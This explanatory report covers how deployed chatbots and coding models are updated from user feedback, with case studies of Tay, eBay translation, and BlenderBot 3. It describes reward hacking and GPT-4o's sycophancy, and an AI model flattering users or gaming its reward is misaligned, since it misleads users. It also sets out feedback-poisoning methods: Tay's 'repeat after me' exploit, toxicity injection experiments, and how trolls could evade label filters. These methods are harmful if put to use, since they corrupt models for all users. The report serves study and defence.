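# Updating deployed AI models on user feedback: how fast it corrects them and who steers the result

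## How user feedback changes a model after release

Companies that run AI chatbots and coding assistants keep changing the underlying models after release, and part of the material for those changes comes from the people who use them. A user clicks a thumbs-down, deletes a suggested line of code or types an irritated follow-up. Deployment feedback is any signal of this sort, produced by people or agents using a released model, that the developer then uses to change that model. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision, using tools such as a web browser or a command line.)

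The pace of these changes varies widely. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) lists five major updates in about a year to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, releases a new version of its coding model Composer as often as every five hours, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues. Such a fast cycle could remove a fault before most users meet it, but it could also carry users' tastes, mistakes or tricks into the model before anyone at the company has looked at them. The question is whether continuous updating fixes faults sooner or lets users and agents steer the model's drift, meaning a gradual change in behaviour over successive updates that nobody decided on.

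### What training does to a model

A language model is a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple, connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and together the weights determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers first set the weights in pre-training, during which the model processes billions or trillions of examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips weeks or months. Developers don't repeat pre-training to correct a model's answers after release. They adjust the existing weights instead, mostly by one of two methods.

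Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good responses. Each example pairs an input with the response the model should have produced, and training shifts the weights to make that response more likely. People or other models can write the responses. The model's own past attempts can also serve as examples if the good ones are separated from the bad, which can be done with user feedback. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) built a small shopping agent that worked through 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted.

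Reinforcement learning needs no example answers. The model writes its own responses, a scoring procedure gives each one a number called the reward signal, and the update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. OpenAI combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves. Users cannot score every response written during training, so developers often train a separate model, called a reward model, to predict the rating a response would get and use its prediction as the reward signal.

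A reward signal stands in for something the developer cares about but cannot measure directly. A model can therefore learn to raise the signal without doing what it was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. Jackson and colleagues give the example of a model that splits code into artificially small functions because a complexity metric scores small functions well. User approval has the same weakness. In spring 2025, OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the rewards for GPT-4o in an update that turned out markedly sycophantic, meaning that the model told users what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

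Either method can also damage abilities that the developer meant to leave alone, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the evidence, including experiments in which a model's domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension all declined as fine-tuning went on. Users see only that the answers get worse, but the survey notes that part of the measured loss is recoverable, because the model still has the knowledge and has only stopped applying it to the task.

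### Weights, memory and conversation

When people say a chatbot "learns from its users," they may mean any of three processes. Only one of them, changing the model's weights, affects everyone who uses the model.

Within a conversation, the model bases each reply on the text so far, called its context, so someone who writes in rhyme may well get rhyme back. The model's weights do not change, and the effect ends with the conversation. Some of the abusive posts by Tay, the chatbot Microsoft launched on Twitter in March 2016, simply repeated what users had just typed.

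Memory carries feedback into later conversations. The system saves notes outside the model, such as that a user is vegetarian, and adds them to the context of those conversations. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists memory as a feature of the product, separate from the model. Notes can also record lessons about how to do a task. *Learning on the Job* (2026) describes an agent whose weights never change and which learns only from the feedback it receives after each task. In the version with the least feedback, the agent is told only whether the database ended up in the right state, which is about as much information as a customer gives by confirming that a problem is solved.

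The difference between storing a lesson in notes and training it into a model's weights matters most when the lesson turns out to be wrong. An engineer can find a bad note and delete it, but *Always-On Agents* (2026) points out that a fact can't be removed from a weight matrix the way a row can be removed from a database. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) adds that once training has spread a lesson across the weights, it is much harder to trace where the lesson came from or make it expire. A developer who regrets an update usually has to restore an earlier version of the whole model or train against the fault, and either can disrupt things that were working.

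A model can be trained to retain in its weights what it has learned in context. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026) had models play two text-based puzzle games without being told the rules. The models wrote notes on what they found out and kept them in context. Their success rates rose as the notes accumulated, then levelled off as the notes filled the available space. The researchers then trained the models to answer without the notes as they would have with them. Success rates rose above the earlier plateau, and the improved models played again to gather better notes. The games always gave accurate feedback, so the experiment leaves open what happens when the notes come from interactions with people, whose feedback can be mistaken or merely polite.

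### Kinds of feedback and kinds of update

Explicit feedback is a rating given on purpose, such as a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a heart. It is fairly easy to interpret but awkward to collect. In *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI*, Tahaei (2026) reviewed the feedback tools that companies offer and found that they were hard for users to discover, unclearly worded and designed with little attention to how users benefit from giving feedback. Prompting people for ratings also interrupts them.

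Implicit feedback is a judgement inferred from people's behaviour during ordinary use. Cursor's Tab model, which suggests a programmer's next edit, handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe training it on which suggestions people accept or reject. Reactions in conversation are harder to interpret than a keypress. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, searched two large collections of chat logs for users' reactions and tested whether a model improves when it is trained on what users said was wrong as well as on whether they were pleased. The added detail helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

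A person or a program has to decide which user reactions the model should learn from. Kongsilp trained a separate small model to do this, and its first version classified "Thank you so much for trying! I'll look on my own" as full praise, with more than 90 percent confidence. Training the agent on errors like that teaches it to repeat its failures.

The other distinction is timing. In a batch update, the developer trains a new model version on accumulated data and releases it all at once. OpenAI's GPT-4o updates were batch updates, each combining many adjustments that staff had first tested separately. In online learning, the developer repeatedly updates the model on data from its own current use. The difference is a matter of degree, since even Cursor's five-hour cycle collects a batch of data before each update.

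Short cycles have the technical advantage of keeping the training data on-policy, meaning that it was generated by the same version of the model that is being trained. Feedback on an older version describes habits that the current one may have lost, and Jackson and colleagues warn that training on such feedback makes it easier to push a behaviour past the point where it helps. Dong and colleagues likewise found that on-policy training did less damage to abilities outside the games than training on another model's outputs.

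### The correction lag

The correction lag is the time from when a fault first appears to the release of a model without it. It has six stages, and deployment feedback speeds up some of them much more than others.

1. The fault shows. Feedback cannot bring this forward, because a user has to run into the fault first. Wide use can: some situations come up only at scale, as OpenAI observes, and no training process covers them all.
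2. Someone notices. Here the saving is potentially largest. Composer's developers receive a user's reaction within an hour of a suggested edit, where a conventional cycle may wait for complaints to pile up or for an internal tester to stumble on the problem.
3. Someone gathers examples. Conventionally, paid annotators write or rate responses. Deployment feedback arrives with the situation, the model's response and a verdict of sorts already attached.
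4. The developer trains the model. Feedback does not make the computation any faster. Frequent small updates shorten the wait for the next training run, but they need large volumes of data because the signal is noisy.
5. The developer tests the result. Feedback leaves most of this work untouched.
6. The developer releases it. This too takes as long as before, and depends on how quickly the company can replace one version with another without breaking the service.

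The gain at the second stage applies only to faults that users can see and are likely to object to. In one of Kongsilp's experiments, a simulated customer talked to a service agent but could not see the database where the agent did its work. Most of the attempts the system accepted as lessons were failures that the customer had thanked the agent for. The lag can grow for such faults because the feedback on them is positive.

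Testing limits how quickly user feedback can change a released model. A release gate is a test that an updated model must pass before users receive it. In 2025, OpenAI's gates included automated evaluations, hands-on trials by experienced staff, safety checks, and a trial of the new version on a small share of users. According to *In-Cell Learning* (2026), the main constraint on continued learning after release is the loss of certification, more than computing time. A released model accumulates benchmark results, reviews by testers who deliberately attack it, and sometimes an outside sign-off, but these all apply to one particular set of weights and no longer describe the model users have after an update. A developer that wants to update every few hours has to automate its gates or reduce them, and faster feedback doesn't settle which is acceptable. If a gate relies on the same user ratings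 that were used to train the update, an update that wins approval through flattery will pass.

A rollback restores an earlier version of the model, so it skips the gathering and training stages. OpenAI rolled back the sycophantic GPT-4o update about five days after starting to release it. A rollback works only if the earlier version did not have the fault.

### Who may correct a model

At least three parties have a reasonable claim to correct a model. The user knows whether an answer was useful. The organisation that deploys the model in its own product knows what the product is for and is responsible for how it runs. The developer trains the model and is responsible for its effects on everyone, including people who never use it.

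Anthropic and OpenAI both rank the parties who can direct their models. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, gives the most trust to Anthropic, less to operators (those who build products on Claude) and less again to users, based on each one's role, responsibility and accountability. The order is not strict, and users have some protections that operators cannot remove. OpenAI's comparable chain of command runs from the company to outside developers to users. Its rules let users change a model's tone through hints but require an explicit instruction for a departure from truthfulness or objectivity, so that such changes stay visible.

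These rankings govern instructions inside a conversation. A user who asks for flattery changes only the replies in that conversation. Training on feedback bypasses the rankings. A thumbs-up on a flattering answer has no rank, and the user who gave it probably didn't mean to instruct anyone. But once a developer has combined millions of these ratings into a reward signal, they can shift the model's default behavior for every user and operator.

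The developer still chooses which signals count and how heavily, and OpenAI wrote after the GPT-4o episode that it was responsible for interpreting user feedback correctly. Within those choices, the people who produce the signals steer the model, and they contribute very unevenly. Heavy users supply more than occasional ones, people who give up on the product stop supplying any, and people the model affects only indirectly never supplied any. Jackson and colleagues see training on particular populations as a benefit because it could fit Composer to one organisation's way of writing code. That seems right as long as the people producing the signals are the ones affected by the result, but it is much less clear for a single model that serves everybody.

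Some users may also give false or strategic feedback to change how a model behaves for everyone. This is called feedback poisoning, and it requires only an ordinary account on a service that trains on its users' ratings.

The feedback signal does not have to come from a person. Anthropic says operators sometimes run Claude in automated pipelines with no human user. Under its rules, Claude treats other AI agents in a conversation as sources of information without authority to give orders, unless they hold the role of operator or user (as when one copy of Claude assigns work to others). If a developer trained on logs from such pipelines and counted each accepted answer as approval, those agents would gain an influence over the model's weights that they do not have over a single reply. Sometimes the signal comes from the model being trained. In the puzzle-game experiments, the models wrote their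 own notes, and in two of the arrangements that Kongsilp compared, the agent judged its own attempts.

A model's safety behaviour can also drift without anyone intending it. Hou and colleagues cite a benchmark called TRACE, on which training models on a sequence of new tasks eroded both their safety behaviour and their general ability. A developer who updates a model on feedback about code edits or shopping therefore has to retest its safety behaviour each time, even though none of the feedback concerned safety. For Claude, those tests would cover Anthropic's first priority for the model, that it not undermine appropriate human mechanisms for overseeing AI.

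## Tay on Twitter, March 2016

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it within about 16 hours, after it had posted racist, sexist and Holocaust-denying messages. Reporters and bloggers soon pieced together what users had done to it, but Microsoft never published how Tay updated or how fast, so it is still unclear how much of the damage involved learning. Many accounts nonetheless treat Tay as proof that the public can corrupt a chatbot that learns from its users.

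### Sixteen hours online

Microsoft's research and Bing search teams built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. It wrote in the style of a 19-year-old girl, on Twitter and on the messaging services Kik and GroupMe. Engineers first trained it on anonymised public data and material by professional comedians, according to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019). Microsoft promised on Tay's website that the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it (quoted in Snopes, 2016).

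At 11 a.m. on launch day, users of 4chan, an anonymous message board known for organised trolling, opened a thread about Tay. Russell Thomas, who reconstructed the day on his blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016), saw no sign that their first hours of random baiting had changed the bot. At about 4:50 p.m., a Twitter user discovered that Tay would post any text that followed the words "repeat after me." Five minutes later, someone posted instructions on 4chan.

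BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* describes one user who tried to get Tay to make an anti-Semitic remark. Tay replied that it wasn't one to comment on such issues, so the user told it to "repeat after me," and it made the remark. Others used a picture of Hitler to exploit a feature that circled a face in a photo and posted a message over it.

Shortly after midnight Tay signed off with a tweet about needing sleep. By then it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016), and staff spent the morning deleting many of the most offensive ones. Microsoft told reporters it was making adjustments, and blamed a coordinated effort to abuse what it called Tay's "commenting skills." On 25 March Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised in Microsoft's *Learning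 from Tay’s introduction* (2016) and wrote that Tay would return only when the company was more confident it could anticipate malicious intent.

Five days later, staff accidentally reactivated Tay during testing. It got stuck replying to itself, posting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. Meyer (2016) reported in *Microsoft's Tay 'AI' Bot Returns, Disastrously* that these messages filled the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. Microsoft took Tay down again and in December 2016 launched a successor, Zo, at first by invitation only. Zo refused to discuss politics and religion, and if a user persisted, it left the conversation with a line such as "im better than u bye." BuzzFeed still got controversial replies from it, according to Mind Matters (2018). Microsoft kept Zo running until 2019.

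### Echoing or learning

Tay could have repeated thousands of slurs at users' request without changing as a program. It learned from users only if what one person typed altered what it later wrote to someone else. Only in that case is Tay an example of deployment feedback going wrong. Otherwise, Microsoft had failed to stop people from posting their own words through Tay's account.

Tay posted some of its offensive tweets without being asked to repeat anything. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that Gervais had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism." When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay said it was made up. IEEE Spectrum takes the Gervais tweet as evidence that Tay had internalised the trolls' language.

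MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, reads the case in the same way. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, includes it under the name "Tay Poisoning" and divides it into four steps:

1. The attackers reached Tay through ordinary Twitter messages.
2. They exploited a feedback loop, since Tay used its conversations with users as training data.
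3. They skewed that data towards abusive language by repeated abuse, using "repeat after me."
4. Tay learned to produce such language and posted it, unprompted, to users who had done nothing to provoke it.

Little published evidence supports the last two steps of this account, in which Tay is an early case of feedback poisoning. An early version of the entry, preserved by Hack Liberty, cites only Lee's apology, and Lee blamed "a vulnerability" without explaining what it was or mentioning corrupted training data. The current entry adds the IEEE Spectrum article, whose example of unprompted abuse is the Gervais tweet. The entry also lists Microsoft as having reported the incident, so MITRE may have had inside information, but the entry includes none that would settle the matter.

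The Gervais tweet has other possible explanations. Thomas thought Tay had linked Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism and then attached all three to the wrong person, a typical mistake for a program that builds sentences from a large body of text. Such a program could make that mistake from its original training data, before any troll wrote to it. The blog Ftrain described Tay as storing pieces of users' messages and rearranging them into replies. That would be a kind of learning, but closer to storing text than to changing a model's weights.

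A third possibility is that Tay adapted to each user separately. On launch day, one of its developers told BuzzFeed that Tay would get smarter in how it "can speak to you" (quoted in Walker, 2016), and the website promised a more personalised experience. If Tay learned only in this way, a troll would have spoiled only their own conversations.

Tay's statements were also too inconsistent to suggest a steady shift under pressure. Within 15 hours it called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and also wrote "i love feminism now." The Verge found two contradictory replies about Caitlyn Jenner, neither of which anyone had asked Tay to repeat. A program drawing on a mixture of texts would contradict itself like this whether the texts were years old or had arrived that afternoon. The contradictions are therefore evidence against the popular story that the bot was converted to Nazism, but they don't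 rule out learning.

Thomas at first believed roughly what MITRE later wrote, that text users fed to Tay through "repeat after me" became material for its later tweets. He withdrew the claim after looking for examples and finding none. His search could not be exhaustive, because Microsoft had deleted many of the tweets and many surviving screenshots came from the trolls themselves, who had no reason to include the preceding message. He also had no access to Tay's code.

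Two tests could have shown whether Tay was learning from users or only echoing them. Microsoft could have searched the complete logs for phrases that one user had supplied and that Tay later used, unprompted, with another. It could also have put the same harmless questions to a copy of Tay saved at launch and a copy saved at midnight. Only Microsoft could have run either test, and it has published no such results.

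The developer of a much smaller chatbot did have the logs. In a comment that Thomas reproduces, the developer said the bot became "casually racist" a day or two after launch, and traced the change to one particularly vitriolic user. The developer left it running to see whether it would recover. After some months of other conversations, the racism was rarer but had not gone away. This is one anonymous anecdote, but unlike the Tay evidence, it identifies the source of the change and describes a later effect on other people's conversations and a slow, incomplete correction through further use. Researchers have since tested such poisoning in controlled experiments, including by a single user.

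### What Microsoft had prepared for

Lee wrote that before the release, the team had built in a lot of filtering, run extensive studies with diverse groups of users and stress-tested Tay under a variety of conditions. Microsoft sources told BuzzFeed News that the filters covered vulgarity. Tay also gave safe, canned answers on some subjects, including Eric Garner, a Black man whom New York police killed in 2014, and Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the video game industry. It isn't clear whether the Gamergate answer was there at launch or staff added it during the day.

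These precautions suited cases where an ordinary user raises a sensitive subject and the bot composes something crude, but the "repeat after me" command let users supply the words themselves. A vulgarity filter passes a politely worded denial of the Holocaust, and canned answers help only with subjects somebody has thought to list. WBOI (2016), a public radio station, reported that chatbots usually blocked words such as "Hitler" and "genocide" and that Tay apparently did not. Such a block would have caught the crudest tweets. Catching the rest would have required either checking the meaning of every tweet before it was posted, whoever had supplied the words, or removing the command.

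The user studies had a similar gap. Lee described the stress tests as meant "to make interacting with Tay a positive experience," and people who take part in such a study have little reason to look for ways to humiliate the company. Trolls on Twitter had a strong incentive to do so because they could show everybody the offensive tweets they provoked. Once one person found a trick, thousands of others could use it within minutes.

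Thomas argued that ordinary software testing should have caught the flaw. He believed that "repeat after me" was a hand-written rule left over from an earlier stage of development. In a later post, quoted in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, he traced it to ALICE, an open-source chatbot library that contains such rules. If he was right, the attackers found a forgotten command rather than teaching Tay anything. Microsoft never confirmed this, and the command may have been deliberate. Fortune (2016) noted that older chatbots, such as SmarterChild, also kept users talking by repeating their statements.

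### Why Xiaoice had no such trouble

Microsoft had some reason to expect a quieter launch. Its chatbot Xiaoice had been running in China since 2014 without a comparable incident. Lee put its audience at some 40 million people, but that figure is uncertain. GeekWire cites a book by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that gives six million users, and *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (Vanian, 2016) reported that Xiaoice chatted with 15 million of its 40 million followers on Weibo, a Chinese social network. Even six million is far more people than any user study could reach.

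The most common explanation is censorship. Peter Bright of Ars Technica, whom Santa Clara University quotes in a comparison of the two bots, argued that Chinese censors and the self-restraint they induce may have protected Xiaoice. Nobody could teach it about the Tiananmen Square massacre, for example, because the messages would be deleted. Censorship probably explains part of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because Microsoft had also released a similar bot in Japan, which has no comparable censorship, and BuzzFeed News reported no such trouble there either.

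Another explanation is that people used Xiaoice more privately. According to Gizmodo, Smith's book describes users who typically spent 15 to 20 minutes telling it about their day, their problems and their hopes. Someone looking for comfort has no motive to sabotage the conversation, and people have little to gain from sabotage without an audience. But Weibo is a public network much like Twitter, so at least some of Xiaoice's users had an audience.

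The difference could also be that Xiaoice had no command like "repeat after me." Without one, trolls would have lacked the easiest method of attack, whatever the country or platform. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing whether Xiaoice had such a command and whether it learned from its users in the way Tay was supposed to. Without that information, Xiaoice is good evidence that a chatbot can talk to millions of people without a public disaster, but not that learning from them is safe. It was also a poor guide to Twitter, where Tay faced organised opponents on its first day.

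### The case for improving chatbots in public

Lee argued that developers cannot predict every way people will misuse a system, so they have to learn from mistakes and keep improving it with large numbers of users, often in public forums. Lee added that they should enter each forum with great caution and try not to offend people in the process.

Critics replied that this misuse was easy to predict. Zoë Quinn, a game developer whom online mobs had often targeted, argued that a bot that learns to speak on Twitter will naturally learn abuse, and that designers who don't ask how their product could hurt someone have failed. The designer and researcher Caroline Sinders also called the problem a design flaw, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Harvard's *TayTweets with Trolls* reports that critics proposed vetting conversations before Tay learned from them, or letting it learn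 only from private messages.

Lee is right that wide use exposes faults that tests miss, and Twitter users found this one in less than a day. That supports letting developers learn from the public, but not having the model update itself at the same time, since users would have found the "repeat after me" command just as quickly in a bot with fixed weights. A few testers hired to attack the bot could plausibly have found the command before launch, so the critics have a strong case that the problem was foreseeable. Their two remedies are weaker because both protect only the learning process, and Tay would still have posted whatever users told it to repeat.

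People had to correct Tay. A bot that imitates what people write to it has no signal for disapproval, so an outraged reply is one more message to imitate. Lili Cheng, who directed the laboratory that developed Tay, told Fast Company that she woke up to discover the bot had gone rogue. Staff then deleted tweets by hand and kept Tay offline. Switching it off stopped the harm within a day, but Microsoft never released a repaired Tay. If Zo counts as the corrected version, the correction took almost nine months.

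## Chatbots trained on their own conversations, 2018–2023

In the years after Tay, several research groups tried to make learning from users work. Unlike Microsoft, they published how their systems updated, on what data, and how much better or worse they became. The first experiments relied on shoppers and paid testers, who had little reason to cause trouble. Meta then tried learning from the general public, and about 30 percent of those users were abusive or tried to provoke the bot.

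### Star ratings and clicks at eBay

eBay translates product titles for its foreign customers. On its Spanish site, a customer could hover over a title, see the English original and rate the translation from one to five stars. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, gathered 148,000 of these ratings and used them as a reward signal for a translation model.

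The customers' ratings barely reflected the quality of the translations. Three bilingual experts re-rated 1,000 titles, and their scores did not correlate with the customers'. Customers gave one star to a title for bean seeds that the experts rated 4.66 on average. They may have been judging the product, its photo or the purchase as a whole. The experts also disagreed with one another, so rating a title like "Universal 4in1 Dual USB Car Charger Adapter" is hard even for a careful rater. Training on the customers' stars lowered the model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference translations on a scale of 0 to 100, from 28.4 to 28.2. Training on randomly shuffled stars gave the same score.

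eBay's search logs held a better signal. When a customer typed a query in Spanish, the site translated it into English, found matching products and translated their titles back. A click on a title suggested that the customer had found what they were looking for, so Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the model for translating clicked titles with the customer's own words. Someone who had typed "candado" for a bicycle lock should see "candado" again, and not the synonym "cerradura." The retrained model scored 34.5, and the match between titles and queries rose from 46 to 68 percent.

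Kongsilp cites this result as evidence that implicit signals were more useful than star ratings. They were, but most of the gain came from imitating the translations in the search log. A model trained to do this, with no reward for matching the query, scored 34.4 BLEU and matched 63 percent of query words, because training on the log exposed it to some product titles. Rewarding matches added 0.1 BLEU and about five percentage points of matching words, which is what the reward measured. Used alone, the reward would have taught the model to output nothing but query words, so Kreutzer and colleagues combined it with ordinary training on whole translations.

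### A chatbot that asked what it should have said

Small talk has no search box to show what the user wanted. Hancock, Bordes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from Dialogue after Deployment*, built a chatbot that watched for signs of displeasure and then asked. They first trained it on small talk between pairs of people, and trained a classifier to estimate from the conversation how satisfied the user was, on a scale from 0 to 1. What happened next depended on the estimate:

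- Above 0.5, the bot carried on, and the system saved the user's message as an example of what a person would say at that point.
- Below 0.5, the bot wrote "Oops! Sorry. What should I have said instead?" and the system saved the answer as a correction.

The researchers then retrained the bot on the saved examples and tested whether it could pick, from 20 candidates, the reply a person had actually given. A bot trained on 20,000 human exchanges picked correctly 30.3 percent of the time. Adding 60,000 saved messages and 60,000 corrections raised that to 39.7 percent. For a bot trained on 131,000 human exchanges, the same feedback added only 1.6 percentage points. A correction helped about as much as three ordinary messages, presumably because each one dealt with a mistake the bot had just made.

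The user's reaction was a much better sign of a mistake than the bot's own uncertainty. When a classifier trained on 1,000 rated examples flagged a mistake, it was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for flags based on uncertainty. Training the bot on its own replies lowered its accuracy from 30.3 to 22.7 percent, even when the researchers kept only replies that users seemed happy with.

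The users were crowdworkers, people paid small sums for online tasks, and the researchers had told them to chat naturally. Some gave careless answers or misunderstood the instructions. The bot improved even though nobody removed their data, so the method tolerates ordinary sloppiness. The experiment included no users who were trying to corrupt the bot.

### BlenderBot 3 meets the public

In August 2022, Meta put its chatbot BlenderBot 3 on a public website for adults in the United States. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022) argued in *BlenderBot 3* that conversations with paid workers are too few and may not reflect what people want to talk about. Users could give any of the bot's messages a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. After a thumbs-down, they could pick a reason, such as "off topic" or "nonsensical," and add a comment.

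*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) analysed the first 15 weeks, which produced about 227,000 conversations. About 31 percent of users rated something, but only about 4.5 percent of the bot's messages received a rating.

To estimate how many users were hostile, Xu and colleagues called a conversation adversarial if a safety classifier flagged more than 5 percent of its messages. By this measure, about 30 percent of participants were adversarial. They admit the cutoff is fairly arbitrary, but the two groups did behave differently. Crowdworkers judged 75 percent of human messages good in ordinary conversations, but only 45 percent in adversarial ones. The bot did better than the humans in both. The share of hostile users also depends on who hears about the bot. A small advertising trial before the launch had drawn far fewer hostile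 users, whereas after the press coverage many people came to argue about politics or about Meta and its chief executive.

Hostile users rated BlenderBot 3's replies fairly honestly. Crowdworkers agreed with 81 percent of their thumbs-ups, compared with 92 percent in ordinary conversations. Thumbs-downs were unreliable whoever gave them. Crowdworkers thought 53 percent of the messages that users had marked as nonsensical were good. Disagreement about what makes a good reply was therefore probably a bigger problem for BlenderBot 3 than sabotage.

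### Separating helpers from trolls

Meta's researchers had prepared for sabotage all the same. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, started from the observation that trolls are repeat offenders. A single odd label may be an honest mistake, but a user whose labels are nearly all odd is probably lying. In their main experiments, users labelled messages as safe or unsafe, and the aim was to train a classifier on those labels without learning the trolls' false ones. One of their methods works as follows:

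1. Divide the labelled messages into several parts. For each part, train a classifier on the other parts and use it to estimate the probability that each message is unsafe.
2. Score each label by the probability that the classifier assigns to it. If a message is unsafe with probability 0.9, the label "unsafe" scores 0.9 and the label "safe" scores 0.1.
3. Average the scores of all the other labels from the same user.
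4. Combine the two numbers: final score = α × (score of this label) + (1 − α) × (average of the user's other labels), where α is a weight between 0 and 1.
5. Discard labels whose final score falls below a threshold, and train the final classifier on the rest.

The classifier has learned from all users' labels, so the score measures agreement with the crowd, even though users are never compared directly with one another.

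Suppose a helper and a troll label the same four messages (the numbers are invented):

| Message | Probability unsafe | Helper's label | Score | Troll's label | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open insult | 0.9 | unsafe | 0.9 | safe | 0.1 |
| Greeting | 0.1 | safe | 0.9 | unsafe | 0.1 |
| Football question | 0.2 | safe | 0.8 | unsafe | 0.2 |
| Veiled insult | 0.4 | unsafe | 0.4 | safe | 0.6 |

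The classifier gets the veiled insult wrong because the message has no swear words. A filter that looked at each label separately, with a threshold of 0.5, would discard the helper's correct label and keep the troll's false one. Including the scores of each user's other labels, with α at 0.5, corrects both mistakes. The helper's other labels average 0.87, which raises the score of the label on the veiled insult to (0.4 + 0.87) / 2 = 0.63, so the filter keeps it. The troll's other labels average 0.13, which lowers the false label's score to 0.37, below the threshold.

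Ju and colleagues tested this and several simpler filters on messages whose true labels they knew. They assigned about ten messages to each imaginary user and made half the users trolls who gave the wrong label 80 percent of the time. The final classifier had an error rate of 4 percent with no trolls and 31 percent with trolls and no filter. Judging labels one by one reduced the error rate to 19 percent, and the combined score reduced it to 15 percent. A cruder two-stage filter did best, at 12 percent. It dropped every label from the worst users, then any remaining label that the classifier disagreed with. Removing the trolls' data with perfect knowledge would have given 8 percent. Dropping whole users without the second stage gave 23 percent, which was too blunt because even the trolls gave the right label 20 percent of the time.

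The filters failed against trolls who submitted only veiled abuse and always labelled it safe. The error rate was 21 percent without any filter, and the three user-level filters raised it to between 28 and 38 percent. The training data held no correctly labelled examples of such messages, so the classifier's labels tended to match the trolls'.

Large numbers of trolls are a problem for the same reason. When half of all labels were false, the unfiltered classifier did no better than chance, so it could not be used to identify trustworthy users. If false labels outnumbered true ones, filtering would keep the trolls and discard the helpers. A troll could also get through by labeling honestly for a while, then adding a few false labels on the messages that matter. In the example above, a user whose other labels average 0.9 could call the veiled insult safe and still score (0.6 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.75.

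Ju and colleagues also tried the method on 527 messages that people had sent to BlenderBot 3. Taking the user's other messages into account again worked better than judging each message alone, but this tested whether the method could find bad messages, not false ratings.

### What retraining gained

Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all 94,000 public ratings, and it distinguished good replies from bad ones correctly 80.7 percent of the time. Filtering out unreliable users with Ju and colleagues' method raised that to 82.0 percent. A reward model trained on 23,000 judgements from paid crowdworkers reached 88.8 percent, and adding the filtered public ratings raised that only to 89.2 percent. The comparison somewhat favours the crowdworkers, who also supplied the correct answers for the test, but their judgements still improved accuracy far more than filtering the public ratings did.

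The choice of training data mattered as much as the choice of raters. In trials on a small version of BlenderBot 3, training on everything users had typed lowered the share of replies that the reward model classified as good, from 83 to 79 percent. People feared that something similar had happened to Tay. Xu and colleagues then used the reward model to sort the bot's own past messages into good and bad, and trained the bot to make the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. The share rose to 90 percent. Because the same reward model sorted the training data and scored the results, human ratings are more convincing evidence. Crowdworkers approved of 85.3 percent of the full-size model's replies before retraining and 94.4 percent after three rounds of it. On the public website, users gave a thumbs-up to 3.5 percent of messages from the new version, BlenderBot 3x, compared with 2.1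 percent for the old one.

None of this made the small version safer, and in the most hostile conversations its share of safe replies fell from 64 to 60 percent. The reward model mostly measured whether a reply was sensible and on topic, and Xu and colleagues suspected that some of the messages it rated as good were unsafe. To fix the problem, they found the points in the public conversations where the bot had said something unsafe, replaced its reply with a polite change of subject that they wrote themselves, and trained on the result. At first the bot changed the subject in harmless conversations too, so they added examples of when not to. The share of safe replies then rose above 99 percent.

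### Poisoning a chatbot on purpose

*A First Look at Toxicity Injection Attacks on Open-domain Chatbots* (Weeks, Cheruvu and colleagues, presented at the computer security conference ACSAC in 2023) tested under controlled conditions the kind of attack that MITRE blamed for Tay's behaviour. The researchers attacked two small chatbots, one built on the language model BART and the other an early BlenderBot. Other chatbots played the ordinary users, and an automated agent played the attacker, which could only talk to the bot, like any user. In a chosen share of the conversations, the attacker replied with abuse at every turn. The researchers then retrained the bot once on what its users had written, including the abuse.

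The table gives the percentage of replies that were toxic afterwards, when the attacker used a purpose-built abusive chatbot:

| Poisoned conversations | BART, ordinary messages | BlenderBot, ordinary messages | BART, abusive messages | BlenderBot, abusive messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 4.6 |
| 10% | 3.4 | 2.7 | 37.8 | 24.4 |
| 30% | 22.0 | 7.6 | 60.5 | 40.1 |

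An attacker who wants a bot to insult polite strangers must therefore supply at least a tenth of all conversations. In BlenderBot 3's first 15 weeks, that would have meant roughly 23,000 conversations, which a group of trolls would struggle to produce by hand but a program could manage. Teaching a bot to answer abuse with abuse takes a far smaller share. Weeks and colleagues think BlenderBot held up better because its makers had trained it on conversations chosen for qualities such as empathy.

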